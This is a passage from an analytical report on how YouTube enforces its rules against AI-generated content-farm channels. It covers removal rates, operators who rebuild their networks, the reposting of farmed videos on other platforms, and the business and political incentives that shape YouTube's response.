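There is some evidence of this quieter enforcement. YouTube suspended most of the AI news channels covered in DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) during the research. But as the table shows, few of the channels in two later studies had disappeared by the end of the research.

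| Channels | When counted | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| DFRLab's Canadian news channels | July 2025 | Most suspended during the research |
| Anti-Labour channels | December 2025 | All those The Guardian reported removed |
| Kapwing's 100 largest slop channels | January 2026 | 16 deleted or emptied |
| DFRLab's 26 war-news channels | March 2026 | 3 no longer active |
| 29 geopolitical channels found by Neylan and colleagues | April 2026 | 4 inaccessible |
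| 13 "ghost creators" channels named by Semafor | September 2026 | All terminated |

The contrast suggests that an enquiry makes removal much more likely, at least for channels that clearly break the rules. It also leads YouTube to look further. After Semafor named 13 channels, YouTube quickly found seven more, so it could connect the accounts once it had somewhere to start.

Researchers could test how much YouTube's routine detection misses by finding 100 suspected farm channels from unrelated networks, reporting a random half to YouTube and comparing how many in each half had been removed a month later. If YouTube had removed 45 of the reported channels but only five of the others, routine detection would be missing most of the channels that YouTube would remove if someone reported them.

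### Operators who return

Terminating a channel has little lasting effect if its operator can quickly build another. Semafor traced the "ghost creators" network to Caleb Chan, whose company, Virelox, promised to make clients go viral. It quotes a post in which Chan said he had lost 95% of his channels in January. In April, he said he had more than 106 running and wanted 300 by May. If both posts refer to 2026, he had rebuilt a large network within about three months.

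Chan also said he created two channels a day on average, so 106 would have taken him less than two months. These are his own promotional claims, and the network YouTube terminated in September was much smaller. But if they are accurate, YouTube had already removed most of his channels once without stopping him. Chan says Virelox is an independent publisher with more than 50 staff, and he called Semafor's coverage a "hit piece".

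Neylan and colleagues found other signs that operators can create channels easily. Five of the channels they studied opened on the same day in June 2025, published their first videos almost simultaneously two days later, and then each posted two or three times a day. They argue that removing accounts isn't enough, and that YouTube should look for videos with the same meaning and for coordinated posting. Google's cluster detection is meant to do both, but its published results don't show how often terminated operators return.

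Some operators keep a channel but change its subject. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada and had nearly 40 million views. During the research, some channels deleted their videos and switched to unrelated subjects, such as true crime. A channel that does this no longer shows up in a study of political videos, but its operator may still be farming views.

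YouTube is testing a procedure that could make such a switch easier. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that some channels facing termination for spam have 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or to delete everything they have published. Channels that delete everything can keep their subscribers, handle and monetisation status. This is fairer to someone who made an honest mistake, but it also lets a farm start again with its existing audience. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the same test as a chance to review and edit videos that may break the policy.

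Operators can also adapt their videos. Five of the Alberta channels used human presenters, and Ross and colleagues suspect that operators hired them because YouTube reworded its rule on inauthentic content in July 2025. That is possible, but the rule didn't require a human face. Riddance AI suggests a simpler reason, that AI video tools still struggle to produce a convincing person talking to the camera. Hiring an actor for $26 a video solves that problem, so operators would have a reason to do it even without the rule change.

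### Do the videos move to other platforms?

Removing a channel from YouTube doesn't remove copies of its videos elsewhere. Clips from New York Reports were still on TikTok after YouTube took the channel down. Riddance AI also found dozens of TikTok accounts reposting extracts from the "ghost creators" videos, some of which posted nothing else.

Other networks were already on several platforms before anyone removed them. Neylan and colleagues found Facebook posts, some with thousands of likes, that had the same thumbnails and stories as the YouTube channels. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) identified more than 300 accounts and other assets that promoted AI personas or deepfakes of public figures on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites.

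This is good evidence that farmed videos can outlast a channel, but it doesn't show that enforcement pushed their makers onto other platforms. Many operators post on several platforms from the start, and other people copy popular clips. None of these studies showed that an operator posted more on TikTok, or that its TikTok audience grew, after it lost its YouTube channels, which is the evidence needed to demonstrate displacement.

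Ross and colleagues asked YouTube to share the creation and ownership history of channels in coordinated networks. These records would help outsiders see which operators had returned to YouTube, but tracking the same people across platforms would require similar records from TikTok and Meta.

### What platforms gain and lose

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" as a priority in his annual letter in January 2026. He wrote that YouTube was "actively building on our established systems" against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos, but he gave no target for measuring progress. Mohan has also defended AI video. Kapwing quotes him as telling Wired that a video that is 75% AI-generated is no better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated.

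Critics say that YouTube's business model gives it too little reason to act. Creative Bloq contrasts YouTube with music services such as Spotify, which has said it will exclude AI-generated artists from its recommendations. These services get most of their money from subscriptions, and every AI track played takes a share of the payments from other musicians. YouTube depends more on advertising, so a mediocre AI video gives it another place to show an ad.

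YouTube's treatment of AI music fits this explanation, because fully AI-generated tracks lose only their subscription payments. But lobbying by music executives may be enough to explain this treatment.

The argument is weaker for videos that replace something else a viewer would have watched. Someone who spends ten minutes on AI-generated kitten videos instead of real ones sees roughly the same number of advertisements. YouTube gains from slop only if it keeps people watching longer or if YouTube pays creators less for it.

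YouTube also loses little revenue by removing individual farms. If the 16 channels on Kapwing's list really received $9.8 million a year, YouTube's share of the advertising revenue would have been roughly $8 million for long videos or $12 million for Shorts. That is at most 0.02% of its annual revenue of about $60 billion, and YouTube would recover some of it as viewers moved to other videos. That loss can't do much to deter YouTube from removing a few large farms, though stricter treatment of all AI video could cost it far more.

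YouTube has other interests in AI video. It offers AI tools for making Shorts and has invested in Animaj, a children's media company. Fortune (2026) reports that a campaigner called the investment "essentially investing in harming babies", while more than 200 organisations were calling on YouTube to act against AI slop for children. YouTube replied that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids and had removed videos that broke its child safety rules. YouTube can offer AI tools and still oppose spam made with them, but a broad restriction on AI video would hurt its own products.

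YouTube has political reasons to be cautious. Semafor notes that platforms faced a backlash for removing health misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that YouTube has been careful with AI videos about public figures. By removing political content farms for spam, YouTube can avoid deciding whether their claims are true. But a single channel that posts varied false videos may be harder to remove under the spam rule than a network that posts repetitive ones.

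YouTube would have a strong reason to act if slop drove viewers or advertisers away. Halprin has said that people who find videos off-putting may leave the platform, but YouTube hasn't published figures on how many do. Kapwing says YouTube worries about how advertisers will react to appearing beside slop, but it gives no evidence that any have spent less. DFRLab saw advertisements on the war-news videos, so advertisers' money was still reaching such material in early 2026. The advertisers may not have known, since they often pay to reach a type of viewer rather than to appear on a particular channel.
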